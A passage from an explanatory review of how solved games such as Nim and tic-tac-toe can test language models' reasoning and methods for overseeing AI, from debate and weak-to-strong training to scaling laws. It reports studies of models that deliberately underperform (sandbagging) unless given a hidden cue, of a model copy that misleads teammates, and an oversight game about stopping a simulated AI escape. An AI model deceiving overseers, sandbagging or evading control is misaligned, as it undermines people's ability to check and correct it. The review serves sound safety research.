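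Oh and colleagues tested two small Qwen3 models on four versions of single-heap Nim, with and without the models' "thinking" mode, which writes out long reasoning before the answer. The versions differed in the starting size of the heap and the limit on how many counters a player could take. Judging by the gains they report, the smaller model won roughly four times as often with thinking as without it, and the larger model about 1.5 times as often.

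Most of this gap closed when the models had to describe the game and its strategy first and then discuss the move with differently prompted copies of themselves. The smaller model reached 81% of the performance it had in thinking mode, and the larger one reached 98%. Much of the benefit of thinking may therefore have come from stating the right rule before choosing a move.

### Tests that would separate reasoning from recall

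The simplest improvement would be to use a larger game. Twenty heaps of up to 1,000 counters have about 10⁶⁰ positions, far too many to memorize or search exhaustively. A model that reliably found winning moves there would almost certainly be calculating nim-sums. When it made a mistake, the tester could check which binary digits were wrong.

This would still only show that the model could apply a rule it had read. To test whether it can work out a strategy, the tester needs a game with new rules. Suppose players must remove exactly two, five or six counters from one heap, and a player who can't move loses. A short program can compute the Grundy numbers:

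| Counters in the heap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grundy number | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The position [3, 5, 6] would show if a model treated this game as ordinary Nim. The player to move can win, because the heaps have Grundy numbers 1, 2 and 1, whose nim-sum is 2. Of the six legal moves, only taking the whole heap of five wins. By Bouton's rule, the position would be losing in ordinary Nim, because the nim-sum of the heap sizes is zero.

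A model could still solve this game by remembering the Sprague–Grundy theorem and computing the table of Grundy values itself. That would be a more impressive use of recall, since the model would have to recognise that the theorem applies and carry out several steps it couldn't have read anywhere. The tester could make the theorem less useful by choosing a game that doesn't split into independent heaps, such as Chomp on an oblong board with some squares already missing.

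Riis suggests impartial games such as Grundy's game, in which players divide a heap into two unequal heaps, as harder tests for self-play systems. He recommends testing moves on boards of many shapes instead of relying on a known winning opening. The same advice applies to language models, since a known opening is likely to be in their training data.

The tester should also give the model the same positions under three conditions: an immediate answer, written reasoning, and written reasoning with the ability to run code. An immediate answer must come from memory or from what the network can calculate without writing anything down. With code, the model can write an exact solver, as Claude Sonnet 5 did for small games in Garrido Merchán's experiments. A perfect score would then be better evidence of its programming ability than of its ability to plan moves.

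None of the five language-model studies above checks moves in a newly invented game against computed Grundy numbers, although each covers part of this design. An invented game may stop being new once someone publishes it, because later models can train on the solution. Testers could avoid this by choosing the permitted numbers of counters at random for each test and computing the answers afresh. They could also train a small model from scratch, as researchers have done with tic-tac-toe, so that they know exactly which games it was trained on.

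## Can training install a shortcut or prevent one?

Researchers who train a model themselves can choose the training positions and their order. If the game has a known strategy and a short list of likely shortcuts, they can try to induce or prevent a particular shortcut and check for it during training.

### Remainders in one-heap Nim

Nim with a single heap and a limit on each move works well for this. Suppose players take between one and five counters per turn, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A heap of six is losing for the player to move, because any move leaves between one and five counters, which the opponent can take at once. Every larger multiple of six is losing too, because the opponent can answer a move of k counters by taking 6 − k, which leaves the next lower multiple of six. The winning move from any other heap is therefore to take the remainder after dividing the heap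 by six. From a heap of 23, which is 3 × 6 + 5, the player takes five.

A model might learn only part of this rule. For a heap of 23, a model that can compute only the remainder after division by three gets 2. The remainder after division by six could then be 2 or 5, and the model has to guess between them. A model that can only distinguish odd heaps from even ones has to guess between 1, 3 and 5.

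| Remainder the model can work out | Possible answers for a heap of 23 | Accuracy on all heaps | Accuracy without multiples of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 17% | 20% |
| After division by two | 1, 3, 5 | 33% | 40% |
| After division by three | 2, 5 | 50% | 60% |
| After division by six | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The last column leaves out losing heaps, where the remainder is zero and no move wins, and assumes that the model never answers zero. If accuracy stays near one of these levels for part of training, the model may be using the shortcut in that row. The tester has to know which heaps were in the test, since the same shortcut gives 50% accuracy on one set and 60% on the other.

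The model's mistakes are better evidence of what it learned than its accuracy is. A model that works out only the remainder after division by three would score 50%, and its wrong answers would all be off by exactly three. A model that had memorised 40% of the heaps and guessed on the rest would also score 50%, but its errors would be spread across all the wrong remainders.

A plateau can also mean that a model has fully solved some cases and not others. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025), a network learned to raise numbers to powers and give the remainder after division by a number up to 100. Its overall accuracy rose in steps as it solved one group of divisors after another. For example, accuracy for the divisors 23, 46, 69 and 92, all multiples of 23, rose from 20% to 100% at the same time.

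One control would be to change the limit on each move to four, so that the player has to find the remainder after division by five. Because five is prime, there is no coarser remainder to learn first, and a plateau would need another explanation.

### Choosing and ordering the examples

Training examples could favour a shortcut. Suppose a model first trains only on heaps of 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, 12, 13, 14 and so on, which leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 after division by six. Dividing these heaps by three gives the same remainder, so the shortcut of using three instead of six gets every answer right. It fails on 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 and 11. A trainer who wanted to prevent the shortcut could include those heaps from the start.

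*Installing and Obstructing Heuristics*, which Villani, Daniels and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that training can have this kind of effect. They used Nim as a reasoning task in ordinary language and found that performance levelled off at shortcuts based on coarser remainders. They describe these shortcuts in terms of cosets, here meaning groups of remainders that the shortcut does not distinguish, such as 2 and 5.

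The researchers could also selectively implant these shortcuts or get around them through *curriculum learning*, which means controlling what a model trains on at each stage. This is stronger evidence than a plateau alone because changing the training made the shortcuts appear or disappear.

A similar experiment outside games suggests when a model will learn a shortcut. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, trained transformers to continue sequences of numbers. In one sequence, each number is the sum of the previous three, as in 1, 2, 3, 6, 11, 20, 37. (The researchers kept only the remainder after division by 127.) From the fifth number on, an easier method is to double the previous number and subtract the number four places before the new one. For example, 20 = 2 × 11 − 2.

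This shortcut combines two numbers instead of three, but it can't produce the fourth number because it uses the number four places earlier, which doesn't exist. A model that gets the later numbers right and the fourth wrong is probably using the shortcut. Other sequences have shortcuts that become available later, so the model has to make more predictions without them.

| Predictions before the shortcut is available | What the models learned |
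|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | The shortcut, with little success on the full rule |
| 5 or 7 | The shortcut first, then the full rule |
| 9 or 13 | The full rule directly |

A shortcut that fails on only one prediction adds little to the total error, so training does little to correct it. When Chen and colleagues made the first prediction count 40 times as much, the models no longer went through a shortcut phase, but they took longer to get the later numbers right. The equivalent in Nim would be to give more weight to heaps where the shortcut fails.

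Chen and colleagues also found that adding tasks gradually can help a model learn rules that it can't learn all at once. In one experiment, each sequence followed one of several rules, and the model had to work out which. No model they tried learned four rules when they trained it on all four together, but a two-layer model learned all four when they added the rules one at a time.

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) suggests that a model that learns a simple rule first needn't get stuck on it. In the study, networks learned a rule with some exceptions. They did better on the exceptions when training moved from simple examples to complex ones than when the order was mixed, and much worse when it moved from complex to simple.

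Training in the reverse order ended with no exceptions, so those networks might have forgotten them. To check, the researchers retrained every network, ending with the same mixed set of examples. Forgetting explained the harm done by the reverse order, but the benefit of starting with simple examples remained.

The order of training can also change how a network gets its answers. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) tested two curricula on parity, one that gradually lengthened the problems and one that gradually removed hints. With either curriculum, the network learned to attend to the correct earlier step at each point. A network trained directly on the full problem spread much of its attention over the wrong steps, even after training on many more examples.

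In all these cases, the researchers changed which examples the model saw at each stage, or how much each one counted. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) distinguishes this from presenting the same examples in a different order, which can also matter. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) describes an experiment that trained small networks on modular arithmetic using 0.3% of the possible inputs. The networks reached 99.5% accuracy on new inputs with either of two fixed orders, but not with a random order. An auditor who checked only the content of the training examples would miss this difference.

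The same paper argues that the order of training examples has more influence on a network that starts from scratch, because the network has no earlier learning to compete with it. If so, experiments on small new networks may overstate how easily a trainer could install a shortcut in an existing language model by reordering its examples.

### Reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe

Training can also produce a shortcut that nobody intended. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked for such shortcuts in three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights trained on tic-tac-toe. The models wrote out some reasoning and then a move. Nagar and Tan trained them with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They rewarded legal moves, the right format and agreement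 with an exact solver.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best of the three models. The researchers described the board in words or drew it with text characters, and sometimes replaced X and O with random symbols.

| Training and measure | In words | In words, random symbols | Drawn | Drawn, random symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No game training, best moves | 8.0% | not tested | 12.2% | not tested |
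| Trained on best moves, best moves | 71.6% | 61.9% | 47.4% | 41.9% |
| Trained on legal moves and then best moves, best moves | 75.6% | 70.1% | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Trained on legal moves only, legal moves | 100% | 96.5% | 65.6% | 54.5% |

Nagar and Tan summarise the effect of drawing the board as a fall from 73% to 44%, which is slightly larger than the fall in the table. They take this as evidence that the model depends on the wording of the prompt and has not formed an abstract picture of the board.

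That seems right, but the drop is weaker evidence about the model's strategy. In the last row, a model that always made legal moves when the board was described in words made them only 65.6% of the time when the board was drawn. It must often have misread which squares were free. If the model trained on best moves made illegal moves equally often, it chose the best move about 72% of the time when its move was legal, which is almost exactly its accuracy with boards in words. Misreading the board could therefore explain the whole drop.

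The researchers also compared the model's moves on boards that are rotations or mirror images of each other. The model chose corresponding moves on 56.7% of these pairs when similar boards had been in its training, and on 57.7% when they had not. Some boards have several equally good moves, so a good player could choose moves that don't correspond. On pairs with a single best move, the figures were only 60.0% and 62.7%. A player that treated rotated and mirrored boards alike would score 100%.

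The model didn't follow symmetry consistently, but its moves on mirrored boards were related. In a separate breakdown, it found the best move in 62.1% of positions that had only one. If success on one board had nothing to do with success on its mirror image, both moves would be right only about 38% of the time, and few pairs of mistakes would match. The model's moves matched more often than that, which could mean that it had learned some of the symmetry, or that easy positions were easy whichever way the board was turned.

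Memorising positions doesn't explain the model's results well. When Nagar and Tan kept some boards out of training, along with all their mirrored and rotated versions, the model scored 71.9% on them and 72.9% on the training boards. In positions with at least five legal moves, it chose a best move 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random play. So it had learned something general about the game, though not enough to play perfectly.

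The overall accuracy slightly overstates how well the model chose moves, because the test included finished games, which make up 17% of all tic-tac-toe positions. The model only had to recognise that these games were over, and it did so 97.8% of the time at the first saved stage of training. If the 75.6% includes finished games, the model was about 71% accurate in positions where it had a move to choose.

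### Looking for game concepts inside the models

To find out what training had changed, Nagar and Tan used *sparse autoencoders*. A language model represents a piece of text at each layer as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that turns this list into a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then rebuilds the original list from them. Its training minimises

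reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features,

where λ sets how strongly the second term pushes features towards zero. Ideally, each remaining feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as "the top row is full".

The researchers trained their autoencoders on general web text and then applied them to all 5,478 legal tic-tac-toe positions. They rebuilt the model's activity from the features and used t-SNE to plot each position as a point on a flat map. They then measured how cleanly the map's main axis separated positions by whose turn it was, the stage of the game, the strategic situation (for example, whether the player had to block) and symmetry.

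As a check, they also trained simple classifiers to predict most of these properties directly from the model's activity, without the autoencoder or the map. For symmetry, they tested whether mirrored and rotated boards produced more similar activity than unrelated boards did. On these direct tests, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1.

| Property | Map separation before training | Map separation after | Direct test before | Direct test after |
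|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation | 82 | 194 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Symmetry | 26 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The stage of the game became much more prominent on the map, while strategy and symmetry stayed weak. Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the model to rely more on information already plain from the prompt and did not give it new strategic concepts.

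The map measures how much a property stands out, so a low figure for strategy doesn't show that the information is missing. In the first row, the separation by turn fell 17-fold, yet a classifier could still identify whose turn it was with perfect accuracy.

Training the autoencoder on general text is another weakness. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that an autoencoder trained on broad text uses most of its limited number of features for common patterns, leaving few for a specialised subject. Tic-tac-toe threats are presumably rare in web text. Nagar and Tan chose general text because features learned from a narrow set of examples may reflect those examples more than the model.

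Autoencoders also don't reliably list what a model contains. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that in one case, autoencoders differing only in their random starting weights shared 30% of their features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered. Good ones existed, but the standard search method failed to find them.

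The direct classifiers avoid these problems and support a narrower version of the conclusion. Some strategic information was present before training, since 0.69 is well above guessing, and training didn't make it easier to extract. But the model's play improved greatly during training. It may have learned to use information it already had, or it may have computed its moves in parts of the model that the classifiers didn't cover.

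One such place is the written reasoning. The researchers recorded the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, so their measurements would not capture any looking ahead it did while writing, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge.

The paper's examples of written reasoning are weak, though. In one, X could win immediately by taking the centre and completing the middle row. The model took the centre but wrote that this would complete a diagonal, which already contained an O. In another, it wrote that the board was full when four squares were empty, and failed to block a winning move.

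A third example can't show whether the model can plan, although its explanation reads like planning. Playing O, the model wrote that if it took a certain square, X would have to block, and that O could then force a win. Nagar and Tan note that the move was optimal and that the model misdescribed the board. X already had two ways to win on the next turn, so O would lose whichever of the two empty squares it chose, which made both moves equally "optimal".

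Nagar and Tan also tested which parts of the network affected the move. They made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. While the model processed the second board in each pair, they copied in its activity from the first board at layer 25 of 28. The model then chose the first board's best move 66 times, up from 10 without the copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, so the features that became prominent around layer 12 weren't enough to determine the move. The experiment shows where the board's influence on the move becomes decisive, but not how the model calculated the move.

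The weak results for symmetry are even less informative about reasoning, because a program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by searching every continuation, without detecting that two boards are mirror images. Recognising threats is more important, because a good player has to find the square that blocks one. But even for threats, it's hard to say what score would count as low without running the same classifiers on a model that plays perfectly.

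The models were also very small by current standards, and Nagar and Tan limit their claims to models of this size with this kind of training. When they had the trained Qwen model play complete games, it lost 84 of 154, all to stronger frontier models, which may represent the game quite differently.

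## Can solved games test methods for overseeing AI?

Researchers have so far used the oracle to check a player's moves, but they could also use it to check the verdicts of the player's supervisor.

People already ask AI systems for work they can't fully check, such as very long programs. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how a weaker overseer, human or machine, can correctly judge a stronger system. One idea is to have a second system criticise the first. Such methods are hard to test because scoring the overseer requires the right answers, and in the cases that matter most nobody knows them.

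### What a test of oversight needs

A test of an oversight method needs questions whose answers the experimenter knows but the overseer does not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a set of questions chosen to meet this condition. Ordinary people also had to be able to form an opinion on them beforehand. These aims conflict because the topics people feel most strongly about, such as party politics, often have no agreed answer.

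Many experiments create a gap between the overseer and the system by withholding information from the overseer, who might have to answer questions about an article that only the AI advisers have read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) calls this limit artificial, because a superhuman AI would also be better than people at mathematics, logic and much else. In a game like Nim, both sides see the whole board, so the gap comes from skill.

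The tester can also choose the size of that gap. One judge might know only how to copy moves when the heaps come in equal pairs, another might check the last binary column, and a third might search three moves ahead. Adding heaps makes the positions harder, and a program can generate any number of new positions with their answers.

The tester should measure how well the judge does without the oversight method, since a method that doesn't improve on this is useless. Reporting the judge's accuracy separately for good and bad recommendations also helps, because a judge who accepts everything could otherwise look skilled.

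A solved game has no unclear goals, no missing facts and no consequences outside the board, all of which make real oversight difficult.

### A debate over one Nim move

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system tries only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

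In Go, for example, a novice can't tell whether AlphaZero has suggested a good move. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show a reply, the first can answer it, and the two can continue until the game ends. The novice then only has to count the score.

A Nim debate can be much shorter. In the position [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], Zhou and Riis's five-heap system favoured taking eight from the last heap. Suppose an adviser recommends this move, which leaves [1, 3, 5, 5, 1]. The judge has never heard of nim-sums but knows that a player who leaves the heaps in equal pairs can win by copying the opponent's moves.

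A critic answers by taking the whole heap of three. This leaves [1, 0, 5, 5, 1], a pair of ones and a pair of fives, with the adviser's side to move. The judge can see that the critic's side now wins by copying the adviser's moves. This one reply shows that the recommendation was wrong, because a winning move has to work against every reply.

But the critic has to find that reply, the only winning one among 15 legal moves. If the critic takes just one counter from the heap of three, the adviser can take the other two and reach the same paired position, with the critic to move. The judge then watches the adviser win and accepts a losing move.

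It takes more work to confirm a good recommendation. The winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine, leaving [1, 3, 5, 5, 2]. If the critic tries one reply and loses, the judge has learned only that this reply fails. To be certain, the judge needs an answer to all of them. Copying takes care of any move in the two heaps of five, which leaves six replies in the other heaps:

| Critic's reply | Other heaps left | Adviser's answer | Pair left |
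|---|---|---|---|
| Take the heap of one | 3, 2 | Take one from the three | 2, 2 |
| Take one from the three | 1, 2, 2 | Take the heap of one | 2, 2 |
| Take two from the three | 1, 1, 2 | Take the heap of two | 1, 1 |
| Take all of the three | 1, 2 | Take one from the two | 1, 1 |
| Take one from the two | 1, 3, 1 | Take the heap of three | 1, 1 |
| Take all of the two | 1, 3 | Take two from the three | 1, 1 |

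A judge could check these six lines in a minute. On a board of twenty heaps there might be 150 replies, many needing a long argument, so the judge would have to trust the critic to choose the best one. Irving and colleagues likewise argue that in any debate, a single line of argument is evidence about all the others only if strong opponents chose it. If both debaters have the same blind spot, the judge can reach the wrong verdict without any sign of the error.

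A judge limited to fast computations can check a single supporting argument for any problem in NP. In theory, if perfect debaters take turns arguing, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many games. A fast judge doesn't need debate for Nim, because the judge could compute the nim-sum directly. The tester therefore has to use a judge who doesn't know the nim-sum rule, or a game such as oblong Chomp, which has no known short rule.

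Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, in which a classifier had to identify handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The experiment used neither a game nor an engine.

### Advisers who may be lying

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test in which a chess player gets advice from a single "oracle", which is a strong chess program and not an exact solver. The program's goal is to make the player either win or lose, and the player knows only the probability of each. The player picks a move before hearing the advice, then either keeps it or switches to a move the program suggested, which shows whether the advice had any effect. The paper reports no experiment.

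One difficulty is that blind obedience is sometimes sensible. If a prize is behind one of N doors and the player doesn't know which, the player should follow any adviser who is honest with probability above 1/N. Many Nim positions are like this for a beginner. Only one of the 23 legal moves from [1, 3, 5, 5, 9] wins, so a beginner should obey even an adviser who lies nine times in ten. That obedience wouldn't show whether the beginner can recognise good advice. Offering two moves, exactly one of which wins, would make the test more informative.

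Volunteers on the forum LessWrong tried something similar with human advisers. *Deception Chess* describes a game in which a weaker player faced the program Komodo 12 with help from one honest adviser and two liars. The player won, but at the end was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

At one point the honest adviser recommended a queen move that was a mistake. One of the liars thought it was the best move and tried to talk the player out of it with a made-up warning that the queen would be trapped. Engine analysis later showed that the danger was real. By trusting the liar, the player avoided a possibly losing blunder, so a tester who recorded only which adviser the player trusted would have marked a good decision as a bad one.

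The organiser ran only one more game, which a beginner lost while short of time. Judging single positions would produce data faster. A related post, *AI debate*, offered club players a chess position with a written debate between two pretend AIs.

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) describes a larger experiment with language models. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed four possible chess moves and chose one by vote. In some games, one copy tried to mislead the others. The engine Stockfish scored every move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

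| Team | Median advantage at the end, in centipawns |
|---|---|
| One model alone | 0 |
| Four honest models | +198 |
| Four honest models, warned that one might be deceptive | +46.5 |
| One deceptive model, no warning | −284.5 |
| One deceptive model, with a warning | +145 |
| One deceptive model, with a detector's suspicions shown to the team | +30.5 |
| One deceptive model, with a detector that removes suspects | +262 |

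The detector was a small language model that read the discussion but didn't take part. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that a team shouldn't police itself. Showing the detector's report to an all-honest team also did harm. Members who had the best move but disagreed with the majority gave in 85% of the time, compared with 31% without the report.

These medians come from only 20 games each, so small differences mean little. Warned teams did better with a deceptive member than without one, which is probably chance. The last row also isn't a fair comparison with the others, because the same model was deceptive throughout those games, while in the other games the role passed to a random member each turn.

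Stockfish's scores are also estimates. If the team had started from endgames with seven pieces or fewer, exact tables could have shown which votes turned a winning position into a draw or a loss.

### Weak judges of strong models

Kenton and colleagues used questions rather than games, taking 128 from each of nine sets covering reading, mathematics, logic and other subjects. Weaker models judged arguments by Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a debate, two copies of Gemini argued for opposite answers. In "consultancy", a single copy argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

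Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks. Compared with answering alone, debate clearly helped judges when the debaters had read an article that the judges hadn't, but otherwise it made little or no difference.

In another setup, the strong model chose which answer to defend. When it argued alone as a consultant, it convinced the judge equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent could reply, the judge accepted slightly fewer right answers but rejected many more wrong ones. Rewarding the model according to a judge's verdicts would therefore be less likely to reinforce its mistakes if it faced an opponent.

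*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this use more directly, with a design like the Nim example. A strong model proposes an answer, a critic may attack it, and a weaker judge decides whether to reward the answer.

Some judges seem to do better with a format other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also found that the benefit of debate depends on the judge. But judges differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. In Nim, a tester could teach the same judge one more rule and see what changes.

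Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did use a version of Nim. They gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as the system trying to get past the overseer. They expected each rating to depend on the model's general ability g like this:

rating = lowest rating + α · [ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)].

When the model's ability is below g₁, it can't play the game and its rating stays flat. Above g₁, the rating rises with slope α until g₂, where the model has mastered the game and further ability doesn't help.

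To test this, they asked models to write programs for a game in which players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning strategy is to leave the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16. The ratings broadly followed the expected curve, levelling off once models had found the strategy. But the programs only played against each other, so the experiment tested the shape of the curve and not a method of oversight.

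The four oversight games that followed were not solved. Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed in them when the strongest system was 400 points above the first overseer. Their estimates allowed for intermediate models, each overseeing the next.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
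| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

As the flat parts of the curve indicate, a test based on a solved game can't show whether an adviser helps if the judge already plays the game perfectly, or if neither the judge nor the adviser can play it.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Another approach is to train the strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers and see whether it learns more than the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried this on language tasks, chess puzzles and predictions of which chatbot answers people prefer. They measured success as

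performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. A result of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's errors cost it nothing.

On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap. For chess, the best method was to train a series of increasingly large models, each on the previous model's answers. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that chess students recovered most of the gap when they were only slightly stronger than their teachers, and less as the difference grew.

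In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher model's internal activity whether each of its answers was right, then kept only the more reliable answers. The teacher solved 6.9% of chess puzzles, but a much larger student trained on the filtered answers solved 44.1%. The student solved 38.1% when trained on unfiltered answers and 39.9% when trained on the puzzles' official solutions.

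A student can beat the supposed ceiling partly because the official solutions are imperfect. About 5% of the answers that passed the filter differed from the official ones, and Stockfish often rated the teacher's move higher. Replacing those answers with the official ones lowered the student's score slightly, to 43.6%. An oracle would have listed every winning move. But most of the improvement came from which puzzles passed the filter.

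Uzunoğlu and colleagues also calculate recovery from the untrained student's score of zero instead of the teacher's score. In another pair, the teacher scored 28.5%, the student 41.5% and the student trained on official solutions 54.5%. They report a recovery of 76%, but the formula used by Burns and colleagues gives 50%.

The table shows where each study got its right answers.

| Study | Task | Source of the right answers |
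|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Handwritten digits | Labelled images |
| Miller and colleagues | Chess advice | Proposal only |
| *Deception Chess* | Chess advice | Strong engine, after the game |
| Le Mercier and colleagues | Chess team | Strong engine |
| Burns and colleagues | Chess puzzles, language tasks | Puzzle solutions, labelled data |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Chess puzzles, science and mathematics questions | Official solutions; engine check for chess |
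| Kenton and colleagues | Nine sets of questions | Answer keys |
| Engels and colleagues | Counting to 21, then four oversight games | Solved game for the first task only |

None of these studies asked a weaker judge to assess recommended moves in a solved game. The closest studies used chess with a strong engine, whose evaluations are good but inexact.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might do badly on a safety test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and a developer might then release it without knowing it is dangerous. In a solved game, a tester can measure exactly how far a model falls short of the best possible result, but it is harder to work out whether it did so on purpose.

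In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five language models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a particular cue. An opposing team had to identify those two. One test was tic-tac-toe against an optimal player, where a draw counted as a success. A small ordinary model scored 97% on it, better than some much larger ones, so an honest large model could easily look as if it was holding back.

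In the first round, the investigators wrongly suspected two harmless models of deliberately underperforming at tic-tac-toe, putting the chances at 80% and 90%. Overall, they classified one of the five models correctly, and two once they could train the models further. Training on a single correct example restored both underperforming models to full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too.

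In Nim, a tester could also check whether a model does worse than a random player, because the random player's expected results can be calculated exactly. Suppose a model plays 40 positions in which one legal move in seven wins. A random player would miss the winning move in all 40 only about 0.2% of the time. A model that did so might be identifying the winning moves and avoiding them, or it might be following a bad rule, such as always leaving an odd number of counters, which never wins from [1, 2, 4]. The check would not detect a model that deliberately played at random.

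### Reasons that don't match the move

A model can also make a good move and give a bad reason for it. Suppose a model takes the heap of nine from [1, 3, 5, 7, 9] and explains that this leaves an even number of counters. The statement is true and the move wins, but 15 of the 25 legal moves leave an even number and only one of them wins. The tester can check whether the model follows the reason it gave by trying positions where the even rule and the nim-sum lead to different moves.

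Chess explanations are harder to check. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) collected explanations for moves in 200 endgame puzzles and removed every direct mention of the move. A second model then guessed the move from the board and the remaining text. When GPT-4.1-mini did both the explaining and the guessing, the guesses matched the chosen move 38–40% of the time and the puzzle's solution only 6–9% of the time.

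Two other models guessed the chosen move less than 10% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini may have done better partly because it would often have picked the same move from the board alone. Parfenova tested only the other two models with the board alone, and the edited explanations helped them very little.

Irrelevant explanations did lower accuracy, though. One model ranked the right move among its top three in 42% of puzzles without any explanation, but in 26% when given a short, plausible explanation taken from a different puzzle. An overseer who reads a model's reasons could be misled in the same way.

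*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) describes a program that splits chess commentary into separate claims and checks each one with engine tools. Human annotators agreed with the program on 83–94% of a sample of 35 claims it had marked as wrong, but they also found errors it had missed. In Nim, a few lines of code could check every claim about a nim-sum.

### Would the results apply outside games?

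There are good reasons to doubt that solved games can test oversight methods. A game has fixed rules and a definite end, while people often disagree about what counts as a good answer to a real question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats two-player games as debates about who wins, but acknowledges that few problems naturally take this form. A move in Nim also can't be false or misleading the way a sentence can, so a debate carried out only through moves tests whether the critic can find a refutation, but not whether the judge can resist a persuasive lie.

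Another problem is that a judge that seems to be following a debate about Nim may just be remembering the solution. Burns and colleagues raise a related concern about their own experiments. Their strong models had already learned from human-level work, which may have made it unusually easy for a weak teacher to bring out what they knew.

A tester can address some of these limits by choosing rules at random, which makes memorised answers less useful, and by letting debaters argue in words while using the oracle to mark only the judge's verdict. Disagreement about goals is much harder to reproduce, because solving a game exactly requires a definition of winning.

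The strongest argument for using solved games is that they can expose an oversight method's failures with little effort. If a judge accepts losing moves when the whole board is visible and a three-line refutation exists, that is a reason to doubt the method in harder settings. A success is weaker evidence about those settings, because the method may depend on the game's clear rules. Failures also need careful interpretation, since a language model might misread the board but judge arguments about ordinary text quite well.

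The results of Engels and colleagues suggest that oversight can work very differently from one task to another. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the system hiding the flaw more than the overseer looking for it. A more direct test would compare several oversight methods in a solved game and then on practical tasks with known answers, such as finding bugs in programs. If the same methods did best in both, there would be some reason to trust the game as a guide.
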